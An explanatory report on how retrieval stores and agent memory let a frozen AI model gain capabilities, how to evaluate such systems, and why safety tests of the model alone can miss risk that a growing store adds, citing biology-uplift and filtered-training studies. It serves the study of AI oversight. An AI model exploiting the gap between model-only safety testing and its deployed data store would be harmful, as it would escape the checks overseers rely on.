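# AI systems whose capabilities grow with accumulated data: evidence and oversight

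## How an AI system uses data outside its model

An AI system consists of a trained model and everything the model uses as it runs: its instructions, tools such as web search, and often a data store, which is a collection of records outside the model. The model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training, and the program that runs them. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use, but the data store can change. If a hospital adds this month's treatment guidelines to its store, or a law firm adds its latest contracts, the same model can answer questions it would have got wrong the month before.

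Some AI systems gain abilities from data outside the model, without any new training. It is an open question how large these gains can get, where they level off, and whether testing the model alone can miss a risk that lies in the data.

### Two routes from data to capability

Data can make a system more capable through training or consultation. In training, a developer runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Pre-training does this with enormous amounts of text, and fine-tuning does it again with a smaller, more specialised collection. In consultation, the weights stay the same, and the system looks up records when a request arrives and gives them to the model along with the request. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes software agents that build up a library of skills, makes the same distinction between training and what it calls deployment-time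 learning, where the weights stay frozen and only an external memory grows. What follows is mainly about consultation.

In *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, Sunil, Shravya and colleagues (2026) use symbols to show how a data store changes what the output depends on. For a model on its own, the output y depends on the input x and the weights θ. A system with a data store C first uses a retrieval function R to select records D = R(x, C), and the output then depends on x, θ and D. Changing either θ or C can therefore change the answer to the same question.

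Developers have practical reasons to change C. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, which the makers of many models do not release, and its cost grows with the amount of data. It can also damage what the model could already do. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), these problems have made retrieval the default way to adapt a model to knowledge it was not trained on. The records also remain ordinary text, which a person can read, correct or delete. However, searching on every request takes time, the retrieved text makes the input longer, and a large index needs storage (*Mixture-of-Memories*, 2026).

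The routes overlap a little. Tang and colleagues describe a method that trains a small change to the weights for each document and merges that change into the model whenever a search retrieves the document. The method needs access to the weights and a lot of storage.

### Retrieval step by step

AI systems usually consult outside data through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds records relevant to a request and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, divide RAG into two phases. The operator prepares an index before any requests arrive, and the system then searches that index for each request.

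Preparation starts with cutting documents into passages, usually called chunks. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide to its document search service for developers, gives a default of 800 tokens per chunk (a token is a word or a piece of one), with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbours. A 2,000-token document thus becomes four chunks, and a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk appears whole in the next. Without overlap, a cut can split the sentence that holds the answer, and later steps may not be able to repair it. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) records whether the correct answer survives cutting and filtering, before any search, for chunks of 80 to 140 tokens.

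An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that work like coordinates on a map. This is a separate model with its own weights, trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses vectors of 384 numbers, while a file search tool from OpenAI defaults to 256. OpenAI gives an example in which comparing vectors works better than matching words. The question is "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question, so its keyword similarity is 0%, but its vector similarity is 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake has a keyword similarity of 40% and a vector similarity of 28%.

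The vectors go into an index, which lets the system find relevant records quickly. Comparing a question with every vector would be slow in a large store. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. They used an index that finds the closest vectors approximately, without checking all of them. This is much faster, but it can miss a good match.

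When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector as well and ranks the chunks by closeness. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a chunk vector d, it is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

or the product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system keeps the k chunks with the highest scores, where k is a number the designer picks. Many systems run a keyword search alongside, because exact matching is often safer for names, identifiers and code, as Tang and colleagues note. A further step called reranking may then compare the leading candidates more carefully and reorder them.

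Finally, the system adds the best chunks to the input alongside the question, and the model uses both to write its answer. OpenAI's file search tool adds at most 20 chunks by default, or 16,000 tokens at 800 tokens per chunk. Adding more chunks does not always help. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) cites evidence that language models recall material from the middle of a long input less reliably than material at either end.

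That is the simplest arrangement, with every step in a fixed order. In an agentic system, the model's output determines the next action, so it can also determine whether the system runs a search, what it searches for, and how many times.

### A worked example

Suppose a small manufacturer stores three one-sentence documents and uses an embedding model that produces only two numbers per text. The first is high for text about the K2 pump, and the second is high for text about warranties. (Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and usually no single one has such a clear meaning.) A customer asks how long the warranty on the K2 pump lasts, and the question's vector is (0.6, 0.8). Every vector in this example has length 1, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers.

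| Document | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| A. "The K2 pump moves 40 litres a minute." | (1, 0) | 0.60 + 0 = 0.60 |
| B. "Our products carry a one-year warranty." | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.168 + 0.768 ≈ 0.94 |
| C. "Switch off the K2 pump before cleaning it." | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.576 + 0.224 = 0.80 |

The system keeps only the top document, B, and the model answers "one year".

The manufacturer now adds document D, "The K2 pump carries a three-year warranty", with the vector (0.6, 0.8). Its similarity to the question is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00. When the customer asks again, D ranks first and the model answers "three years", as it would even if D were false. The weights of the model and the embedding model have not changed, nor have the scores of A, B and C. If the manufacturer deletes D, the model returns to its old answer.

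The quality of the answer still depends on the model. If the system kept two documents instead of one, the input would contain both B and D, and the model would have to treat the specific rule as an exception to the general one to answer well.

Lewis and colleagues tested whether replacing a model's index would change its answers. They built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy, then asked the same trained model about 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between those dates. The model got 70% right with the 2016 index for the 2016 leaders, and 68% with the 2018 index for the 2018 leaders. With the wrong year's index, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. The answers to these questions depended almost entirely on the index. The model's weights contributed more on ordinary questions. On a standard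 set of search queries, the system was right 11.8% of the time even when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

### Early history

Searching documents by computer is much older than language models. In the 1990s and 2000s, most systems used keyword formulas such as BM25, which score a document by the query words it contains and give rare words more weight. Around 2014 and 2015, researchers built neural networks that could read from and write to an external memory, such as Memory Networks and Neural Turing Machines, but they trained these networks from scratch for particular tasks. Neural retrieval, which places questions and documents in the same vector space, appeared in the late 2010s. ORQA and REALM joined this kind of retriever to a language model that picked answers out of passages, and in 2020 Lewis and colleagues joined one to a model that writes free text. In 2022,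 RETRO used a store of about two trillion tokens and could match much larger models on some tests. Agents that keep records of their own work came soon after. Du traces them to systems such as Reflexion (2023), which stored written criticism of its own attempts at a task.

### Four kinds of data store

Data stores differ in who can write to them and how fast they change. Both affect whether a tester can run the same test twice on the same system.

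A fixed reference corpus is a body of text that nobody edits after it is compiled, such as the December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. It changes only when the operator replaces it with another copy, so it serves as a snapshot, a dated version that lets researchers repeat a test on the same text. Researchers like fixed corpora for this reason, and some still use the 2018 Wikipedia to train search agents.

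Companies more often have a growing proprietary corpus of contracts, support tickets, engineering reports or patient records. The owner decides who may add to it, and outsiders usually cannot see its contents. It grows as fast as the business produces files. OpenAI's service lets the owner add up to 500 files in one request and automatically splits, embeds and indexes them. Text from a deleted file can still appear in search results for a short time.

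When an AI system uses a live web index, anyone who publishes on the open web can contribute to the data it draws on. Google uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) over its Search index for features such as AI Overviews, which answer a query above or alongside the usual links. According to Google, the index covers hundreds of billions of pages and exceeds 100 million gigabytes. Crawlers update it continuously. To be used in these features, a page must be in the index and eligible to appear with a snippet, and its site must be included in the generative AI features. One question can trigger several related searches at once. Someone who asks the same question a week later may well get an answer built from different pages, and nobody outside Google can restore the earlier state of the index.

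Agent memory is a store that an AI agent fills with notes or records of its own earlier work. Du describes a loop in which the agent reads from memory, acts, and then updates the memory using the action and its result. Because each action affects what the agent reads later, a single bad entry can harm many later steps. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) stresses that memory influences the agent only through retrieval and does not change the model's weights.

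An agent's memory can change many times in an hour. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a commercial version in which each memory store appears to the agent as a folder of text files and holds up to 10,000 entries. The agent can write to the folder by default, but a developer can make it read-only, for instance when many sessions share the same reference material. Developers can also edit entries by hand. Every change creates a new version, and the service keeps old versions for at least 30 days. During that time, an auditor could in principle reconstruct what the agent had in memory on a given day.

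### Testing the model and testing the system

A model-only evaluation tests a model without the data store it will have in use. A system evaluation tests the model together with its data store and tools. In the pump manufacturer's case, a model given the warranty question in a model-only evaluation would have no documents and could only guess or decline. In a system evaluation, it would answer "one year" before document D was added and "three years" afterward. A system evaluation's result therefore applies only to the store's contents at the time of the test, and a report should give the date or identify a snapshot.

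*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from researchers at Google, favors testing whole systems. Developers often do not disclose how their systems work inside, which makes it hard to isolate the model, and a score for the model alone would not represent the product people use. The framework acknowledges that a system score credits the model with abilities that come from the software around it, and that if the system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of its search ability. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) accepts the same trade-off and asks authors to separate claims about models from claims about systems, and to list the memory, retrieval and tools behind each score.

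The two kinds of test can give different results even on questions that have little to do with looking up facts. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked one OpenAI model 401 questions about social bias and safety. They used both the ChatGPT website and the developer interface, with web search on and off, and ran every question three times in each of the four conditions. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. Repeated runs gave inconsistent answers for up to 21% of questions, so a difference of a few points between single runs would be weak evidence of a real difference.

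To measure what a store adds, a tester must also run the same model on the same task with the store switched off. The gain is the score with the store minus this no-store baseline. The gain can be negative. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites a finding that an agent can do worse with another model's memory than with none.

Published comparisons of AI systems with and without retrieval often don't use the same model for both. On a set of real search queries, Lewis and colleagues reported 44.5% for their retrieval system and 36.6% for the best model without retrieval, which was a different and far larger model. Their fact-checking test came closer to a same-model comparison. BART, the language model inside their system, scored 64.0% alone and 72.5% with retrieval, but fine-tuning had given the two versions different weights.

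Tang and colleagues recommend a third measurement, in which the tester gives the model the correct evidence. If a model scores 40% with no store, 60% with retrieved passages and 75% with the correct evidence, the store adds 20 points and a better search could add up to about 15 more. These scores don't prove that the model used the evidence on any particular question, since the answer may already have been in its weights. A more direct check is to remove the evidence, or replace it with something contradictory, and see whether the answer changes.

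Most available tests are poorly suited to data stores that grow. Tang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate agentic retrieval almost entirely on six public question sets. The text behind all six is older than the models now being tested, so the weights already contain some of the answers and the models score well even without a store. Scores on these sets therefore probably understate what a private store can add. The text is also fixed, so none of the six tests a system whose data store keeps changing.

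## The theoretical argument that testing the model alone misses risk

If a data store changes what an AI system can do, a model-only evaluation can miss a danger that appears only when the store is switched on. The argument has four premises:

1. What a system can do depends on its model and its data store together.
2. The store can grow after someone has tested the model.
3. That growth can increase the harm the system might do.
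4. Safety tests and legal triggers look mainly at the model.

If all four premises hold for a system, some of its risk goes unmeasured. The argument doesn't establish how much, and the amount could be too small to worry about.

### The case for looking at data

*Data-Centric AI Governance* by Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) is the founding statement of the argument. It criticises rules that identify dangerous models by their number of weights or the computation used to train them. Gupta, Walker and colleagues define data as any information a model encounters, in training or in use, so a store that the system consults at run time counts as much as training text does. They argue that models alone are not harmful, and that the risk comes from using a particular model with particular data for a particular purpose.

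They describe two things a model can do with data. In retrieval, it outputs something the data already contains, such as a credit card number from a company database. (Retrieval here is broader than the search step in RAG, because it also covers repeating text memorised in training.) In derivation, it combines pieces of data into something that none of them contains. Their example is a system that works out how to build a toy rocket by combining ideas from introductory physics and chemistry textbooks. They think derivation may be the greater concern because it is harder to check. An auditor can search a data store for credit card numbers, but not for a conclusion that nobody has written down.

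Gupta and colleagues also propose measuring the combined effect of model and data with what they call a fluency-correctness curve. Fluency is command of an answer's form, such as its grammar, and correctness is getting the content right. For example, a model that answers "rock, water" when asked what Saturn's rings are made of shows less of both than one that describes particles of ice and rock in a full sentence. They hypothesize that a small model gains most from becoming larger until it is fluent enough, after which better data helps more. A developer would plot each task on the curve and decide whether to shrink the model or remove something from its training data. Gupta and colleagues present this as a framework under development and give no measured curve. They also warn that fluency and correctness partly depend on each other, so the two can't serve as independent axes.

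The paper explicitly assumes that no powerful model can reason without having memorised some data, and that dataset distillation, which shrinks a large dataset to the few examples that matter, is still a long way off. It says the work would need revisiting if models could learn general knowledge from almost no data. Run-time stores already weaken the idea that a lot of data is needed. Adding one sentence changed the pump manufacturer's answer, so the size of a store is a poor guide to its risk.

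Most of the paper's evidence concerns model size or training, and so does not bear on run-time stores:

- On RefCOCO, a test of picking out objects in images, a model with 170 million weights scored 81.7 and one with 3 billion scored 73.4.
- On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, larger language models did not always beat smaller ones.
- On ImageNet, a test of image classification, the best accuracy rose from 81.8% to 84.4% in under a year while the computation fell from 17.6 to 10.2 billion operations. (Figures this small are the cost of running a model on one image. Training takes vastly more.)

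A fourth example comes closer. A version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights beat the larger GPT-3.5 at answering questions after Retrieval Augmented Fine-Tuning. But this method trains the weights to make better use of retrieved documents, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the documents. Later experiments enlarged a store while keeping the model fixed, but the paper includes no such test. Its argument about run-time data is based on how prompting and RAG work.

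### Capability depends on the model and the store together

*Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory* proves that a model's number of weights limits how many facts it can memorise, but not how many it can recall by looking them up in an external store.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested what happens when dangerous knowledge is missing from a model's weights but available in its input. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a standard test of this knowledge. The researchers then wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the input.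 The filtered models performed well when they were given the abstract.

An evaluation of the model alone could therefore have passed a model that could use the dangerous text as soon as someone supplied it. But the experiment was an easy test. The researchers supplied the right passage, so the system did not have to find it, and they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The experiment shows that the models could read and use the missing knowledge, but it does not show that they could plan with it.

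### What "mainly from data" means

Even when every score is known, it can be hard to say how much of a system's ability comes from its data. Suppose a developer tests a weak and a strong model, each with and without the same store, and gets these invented scores:

| | Without the store | With the store |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 50 |
| Strong model | 40 | 90 |

Going from the weak model alone to the strong model with the store gains 70 points, from 20 to 90. If the developer adds the store first, the store adds 30 points (from 20 to 50), or 43% of the gain, and the better model adds the other 40. If the developer upgrades the model first, the better model adds 20 points (from 20 to 40) and the store adds the other 50, or 71% of the gain.

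Averaging the two orders gives 40 points to the data and 30 to the model. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It is a reasonable convention, but there is no true split of the 70 points. Starting from the weak model alone, adding the store gains 30 points and upgrading the model gains 20. The other 20 points appear only when the strong model and the store are used together. The average divides those 20 points equally, but nothing in the scores makes an equal division the right one.

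The choice of scale also determines which model benefits more from the store. The strong model gains more points, but the weak model's score rises by a larger factor, 2.5 compared with 2.25.

A writer could reserve "mainly from data" for cases where the store accounts for more than half of the gain, whether it is added before or after the stronger model. The invented system does not meet this standard. Comparing one named model with and without the store avoids the ambiguity. The store adds 30 points to the weak model's score and 50 to the strong model's. The split hardly matters for a safety assessment, because the finished system scores 90 and a tester who tried only its model would have seen 40.

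### The limit of a frozen model

The strong model in the table benefits a lot from its store. One theory holds that such gains stop when a task calls for new combinations of what the store contains. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) compares an agent's memory to a diary. Someone who writes a lesson in a diary has to look it up and recognise when it applies, while someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it anywhere. An agent with frozen weights can record lessons but can't absorb them.

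They turn this into a bound. Take a field with k basic concepts, say k drugs, where each question asks how two of them interact. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The store holds the correct answer for n pairs, and the system gets all of those right. For every other pair, the frozen model has to work out the answer from the examples it retrieves. Let a be the highest accuracy it can reach on those unseen pairs. The accuracy over all pairs is then at most

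n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

To reach a target accuracy T, the store therefore needs at least

n = N × (T − a)/(1 − a)

With 100 drugs there are 4,950 pairs. If a is 40% and the target is 90%, the store must hold five-sixths of the pairs, or 4,125. With 200 drugs it must hold 16,584, so doubling the number of drugs roughly quadruples the records needed. A model that learns the rule through training may need far fewer examples. How many it needs depends on the target accuracy and how complicated the rule is, and for a simple rule the number need not grow with the number of drugs. This estimate for the trained model assumes that the training method can learn the rule.

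The bound applies only while a is below the target. Better prompts, more examples or a clearer statement of the rule can raise a, and once it reaches the target, the theorem no longer implies any shortage. Applying the bound therefore requires measuring a for each field. Xu and colleagues earlier claimed that information theory guaranteed a ceiling on a for structured rules, but they have since corrected this. Two rules may disagree on so few pairs that confusing them causes almost no errors, so a guarantee also requires the candidate rules to differ on a substantial share of the pairs.

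The paper's worked example doesn't fit current systems well. In it, the answer for two numbers is the remainder when their product plus a secret constant is divided by a large prime. Anyone who knows this formula can find the constant from one example, but the argument relies on frozen models being bad at the arithmetic. A model that can run a line of code could also work out the constant from one stored example if the store contained the formula. The paper acknowledges that it has no experiment on leading models that gives both approaches equal computation, and that existing comparisons favour different methods on different tasks. It also says that a frozen system would refute the argument in a given field if it consistently matched an updated one on new combinations, with the same experience and resources.

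*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) gives a theoretical result on the other side. Schuurmans connected a frozen Google model to a memory it could read and write, and stored a set of prompts that made the pair imitate a universal Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any algorithm. A frozen model with enough memory therefore has no fixed limit on what it can compute. But Schuurmans wrote the prompts by hand, and a company that adds contracts or support tickets to a model's memory won't produce such prompts by accident. The two results are compatible because a frozen model may be able to follow any procedure in its memory and still fail to discover one that isn't there.

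The frozen-model limit thus weakens the risk argument mainly for derivation. If the danger comes from finding a particular record, a low value of *a* offers little protection, because the system only has to return what the store already holds.

### The store can grow after the test

This premise is true of many systems, because companies add files every day and agents write to their own memories as they work. But more records do not necessarily make a system more capable, since it still has to find them.

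Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, showed that how many numbers each vector contains limits which sets of documents a search can return. In the pump manufacturer's store, each vector has two numbers and a length of 1, so all the documents lie on a circle, and a search for the two closest documents can return only neighbours on that circle. A store of 100 documents has 4,950 possible pairs, but a search can return at most 100 of them. Vectors with hundreds of numbers allow many more combinations, but a limit remains. Weller and colleagues built a test set of very simple questions around this limit, and even the best embedding models failed.

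The amount of text that reaches the model is another bottleneck. Xu and colleagues describe a question that requires a chain of facts, none of which the model can guess. If the chain has more facts than the system can place in the input, the system can't guarantee a correct answer, however large the store is. Repeated searches or a longer input can fix this.

These limits make the number of records an unreliable measure of growth in capability. An operator may add a million records and gain nothing. Replacing the embedding model or adding a keyword search, however, may let the system use records that were already in the store, so its capability grows after the test without any new data.

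### Growth can increase risk

*CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI risk over time, defines risk as the expected harm from a system's behaviour, so an outcome counts for more when it is more likely or more harmful. On this definition, the same model's risk can change as it accumulates data, because new data can change how likely a harmful outcome is. The definition alone doesn't show that this happens in practice. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tests whether it does by running the same model with and without its memory. It attributes an unsafe answer to memory only when the answer is safe without the memory and the unsafe answer can be traced to a retrieved record.

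The most serious objection to this premise concerns marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what people could already do. If a dangerous document is on the open web, anyone can find it with a search engine, so an AI system that also finds it may add very little risk. O'Brien and colleagues say of their own experiment that if a model can get harmful text from a search tool, a person could get it with the same tool. Gupta and colleagues likewise want any harm from AI to be compared with what search engines already allow.

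*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) developed this reasoning for models whose weights anyone can download. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) summarises the first paper's method in six steps: identify the threat, assess the risk without the new technology, consider existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily people could defend against it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises policymakers to centre decisions on marginal risk and names search engines as a comparison.

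Two experiments have compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet, and their results differ. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve at a computer, some lasting up to 13 hours. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks. Four people in the group with language models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%), numbers far too small to rule out a modest benefit. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that novices with a model were 1.42 times as likely to succeed, but the interval ran from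 0.74 to 2.62.

The results at the computer count against the simplest version of the objection, since the internet alone was a poor substitute for a model. The laboratory results are more consistent with it. Both studies used models from 2025, which are now well behind the best. Neither study varied a data store, so they can't separate what the models knew from what they looked up, or measure the effect of a growing store.

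The objection is also weak when the data isn't public. A search engine can't find a hospital's patient records or a company's unpublished research, so the relevant comparison is with a person who has access to the same data. The system may still add to what that person could do, if it can combine thousands of records that no employee has time to read.

The answer also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines, a world without modern AI and the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently say which they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that comparing each model with the last one can hide a steady rise in risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the practice a slippery slope.

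The same thing can happen with a store of data. If new records add two points a month to a system's score on a dangerous task, comparing each month with the previous one shows a rise of only two points, even though the score rises 24 points in a year. Comparing against a fixed baseline, such as the score from the first safety test, would show the whole rise.

### Tests and legal triggers look mainly at the model

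*Safe for Whom?* (2025) finds that safety evaluations mostly test a model's responses to isolated prompts, without the interface or context in which people will use it. Many legal triggers are based on the amount of computation used in training, which doesn't change when an operator adds documents to a store.

Some evaluators have begun to test more of the system. The language model group in Zhang and colleagues' study could use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. Encarnación and colleagues recommend that safety testers test the deployed product as well as the developer interface, repeat their runs, and record which sources the answers draw on. If these practices spread, the premise will become less true, at least for systems that search the public web.

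*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* concedes that scoring the whole system is a little like deciding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator. This is a fair reason to test the model separately when measuring intelligence. It matters less for safety, where the concern is what the model can do with the rest of the system.

A better defence of model testing is that a tester can supply the missing data. O'Brien and colleagues did this when they put the abstracts in the input, and their test revealed the capability without any data store. A developer could run similar tests before release, using the most dangerous text it can find, to learn roughly what the model would do if a store contained such text. This works well for retrieval, but for derivation the tester has to guess which harmless-looking records would be dangerous together, and some of those records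 may not exist until years after the test.

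## Experiments that enlarge the data store and keep the model fixed

Most experiments that change a data store but keep the model's weights fixed involve either language models that answer questions with stored text or models that predict protein shapes from related sequences in a database. Larger stores usually help both kinds of model. The gains are large for obscure facts and little-studied proteins, but small or absent in many other cases.

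### The first trillion-token stores

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) reports the perplexity of a model called RETRO with data stores of different sizes. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score of 20 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On a test made of Wikipedia articles, RETRO's perplexity was 19.0 with a 4-billion-token store of Wikipedia text and 3.9 with a store of 1.8 trillion tokens. Part of the improvement came from leakage, because the researchers' filters had missed some overlap between the larger store and the test articles. Size was also not the only factor, since an 18-billion-token sample of the large store gave a perplexity of 20.3, worse than the 4-billion-token Wikipedia store.

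Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built MassiveDS, a public store of 1.4 trillion tokens from web pages, books, scientific papers, code and other text. They connected it to existing models such as Llama 2 without retraining them, and gave the model the three best passages for each question. With fewer than 100 billion tokens in the store, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights beat the 13-billion-weight version without retrieval on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two tests of factual questions. On MMLU and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the smaller model with retrieval never overtook the larger one without it.

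Scores on the factual questions rose with every increase in the store's size, and Shao and colleagues saw no obvious point after which more data brought little further gain. Their comparison with smaller, specialised stores complicates this finding. The table gives the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy in per cent.

| Test | No store | 2018 Wikipedia only | All of MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
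| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MedQA | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |

The Wikipedia store has fewer than 5 billion tokens, under 0.4% of MassiveDS, yet it produced at least about two-thirds of the gain on every test. It produced the entire gain on Natural Questions, which makes sense because that test's reference answers come from Wikipedia.

The steady rise in performance as the store grew is compatible with the strong results from Wikipedia. Shao and colleagues made their smaller stores by random sampling, so a store a tenth of the size held roughly a tenth of Wikipedia. Some of the rise may reflect useful documents entering the store as the sample grew. They also plotted store size on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the amount of data, so the line can keep climbing even if each added document helps less than the one before.

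The store also held useful passages that the search didn't rank at the top. When Shao and colleagues reordered the search results using the correct answer as a guide, which no real system could do, accuracy rose well above what an ordinary reranker achieved. The benefit of the store also depended on the model. Pythia, an older family of models, stayed close to random guessing on MMLU and MedQA with the store, even at 12 billion weights. The OLMo models, trained on more and better data, improved on both.

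### Searching the training data again

Adding a data store usually lets a system look things up and also gives it text that the model never saw in training. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) separated these effects by using the same data for training and retrieval. They trained five models from scratch on a mixture of 13 datasets totaling about 1.2 trillion tokens, then let each model search those datasets while it answered questions. An embedding model with 600 million weights found 100 candidate documents per question, and a reranker of the same size ranked them.

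The smaller models had trained on only part of the data, so the full store contained text that was new to them. Fang and colleagues therefore ran the test again with a random sample about as large as the data each model had trained on. On MMLU and the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, the results were similar to those with the full store. For the smallest model, replacing the random sample with the exact text it had trained on changed its MMLU score by 0.4 points. Most of the gain on these two tests therefore came from text the models had already trained on.

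To express the gain as a compute multiplier, they asked how much more training computation a model would have needed to reach the same score without a store. They fitted a curve to the MMLU scores of the five models on their own:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + e^(−0.7968 × (log₁₀ x − 22.39)))

Here x is the number of operations used in training. The curve starts at 25%, the score for guessing among four options, and levels off at 94.07%, the assumed highest achievable score. The largest model scored 81.86% with retrieval. On the curve, a model without retrieval would need 2.11 × 10²⁴ operations to match that. The largest model used 7.34 × 10²³, so the multiplier is (2.11 × 10²⁴) / (7.34 × 10²³) ≈ 2.88.

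| Weights | Training operations | MMLU alone | MMLU with retrieval | Published multiplier | Multiplier with both scores read off the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 5.64 × 10²¹ | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.28 | 7.8 |
| 12.6 billion | 1.90 × 10²² | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.17 | 4.9 |
| 23.3 billion | 7.04 × 10²² | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.74 | 4.3 |
| 36.8 billion | 1.74 × 10²³ | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.23 | 4.0 |
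| 77.8 billion | 7.34 × 10²³ | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.88 | 4.0 |

The published multipliers average 4.86 and fall from the second model onward. However, the published method divides the computation predicted by the curve by the computation each model used, so a model's multiplier also depends on how far its score is from the curve. The 12.6-billion-weight model did better than the curve predicts, which raises its multiplier, and the largest did worse, which lowers it. The last column corrects for this by taking both scores from the curve. This removes the early rise from 5.28 to 7.17 and most of the drop at the end. With five models, it's hard to say whether the multiplier is still shrinking at the largest size.

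In every case, a model with retrieval beat the next larger model without it. For example, the 36.8-billion-weight model scored 77.8% with retrieval, while the 77.8-billion-weight model scored 76.3% without it, despite using 4.2 times as much computation in training.

The multiplier leaves out the computation needed to build the store and the extra computation for each request. Turning 1.2 trillion tokens into vectors takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, at two operations per token for each of the embedding model's 600 million weights. This is a quarter of the computation used to train the smallest model, but only 0.2% of that used to train the largest. The multiplier also applies only to MMLU, so it would be a poor basis for adjusting a legal threshold counted in training operations.

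The average multiplier was higher for science and mathematics subjects (6.16) than for the humanities (2.52), although a store might be expected to help mostly with recall. Fang and colleagues suggest that scientific and mathematical knowledge may be harder to absorb in training, and that the extra text may also give the model more room to process a question. Replacing the smallest model with the 12.6-billion-weight model changed the answers to 39.7% of the MMLU questions, while adding retrieval to the smallest model changed 28.1%. Where retrieval didn't help, Fang and colleagues think the model more often ignored the retrieved text than was misled by it.

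### Facts and reasoning

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues attached the same data to Llama 3.1 8B, a public model from Meta, and the contrast between kinds of question was sharper. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose from 1.5% without a store to 65.7% with retrieval and 74.0% with reranking. On GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer by searching the web, accuracy rose from 30.6% to 34.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

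Retrieval and reranking raised the MMLU score from 71.6% to 77.7%. The paper also reports a gain of 10.5 points, but this includes other techniques, mainly majority voting (asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer). Majority voting alone raised the score to 75.3%, so only part of the 10.5 points comes from data.

SimpleQA is close to a best case for a data store, since more than 70% of its answers are on Wikipedia. Fang and colleagues used it to test which changes to a store matter. Better extraction of Wikipedia raised the score more than adding well over a trillion tokens of other text, and adding a small number of exactly relevant pages raised it more still. With a common Wikipedia download from November 2023, the system scored 55.4%. With a June 2025 copy that they processed themselves, keeping tables and information boxes that common downloads often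 lose, it scored 69.0%. Adding all the other datasets brought it only to 73.7%. When they instead added the non-Wikipedia pages that SimpleQA lists as sources, it reached 85.2%.

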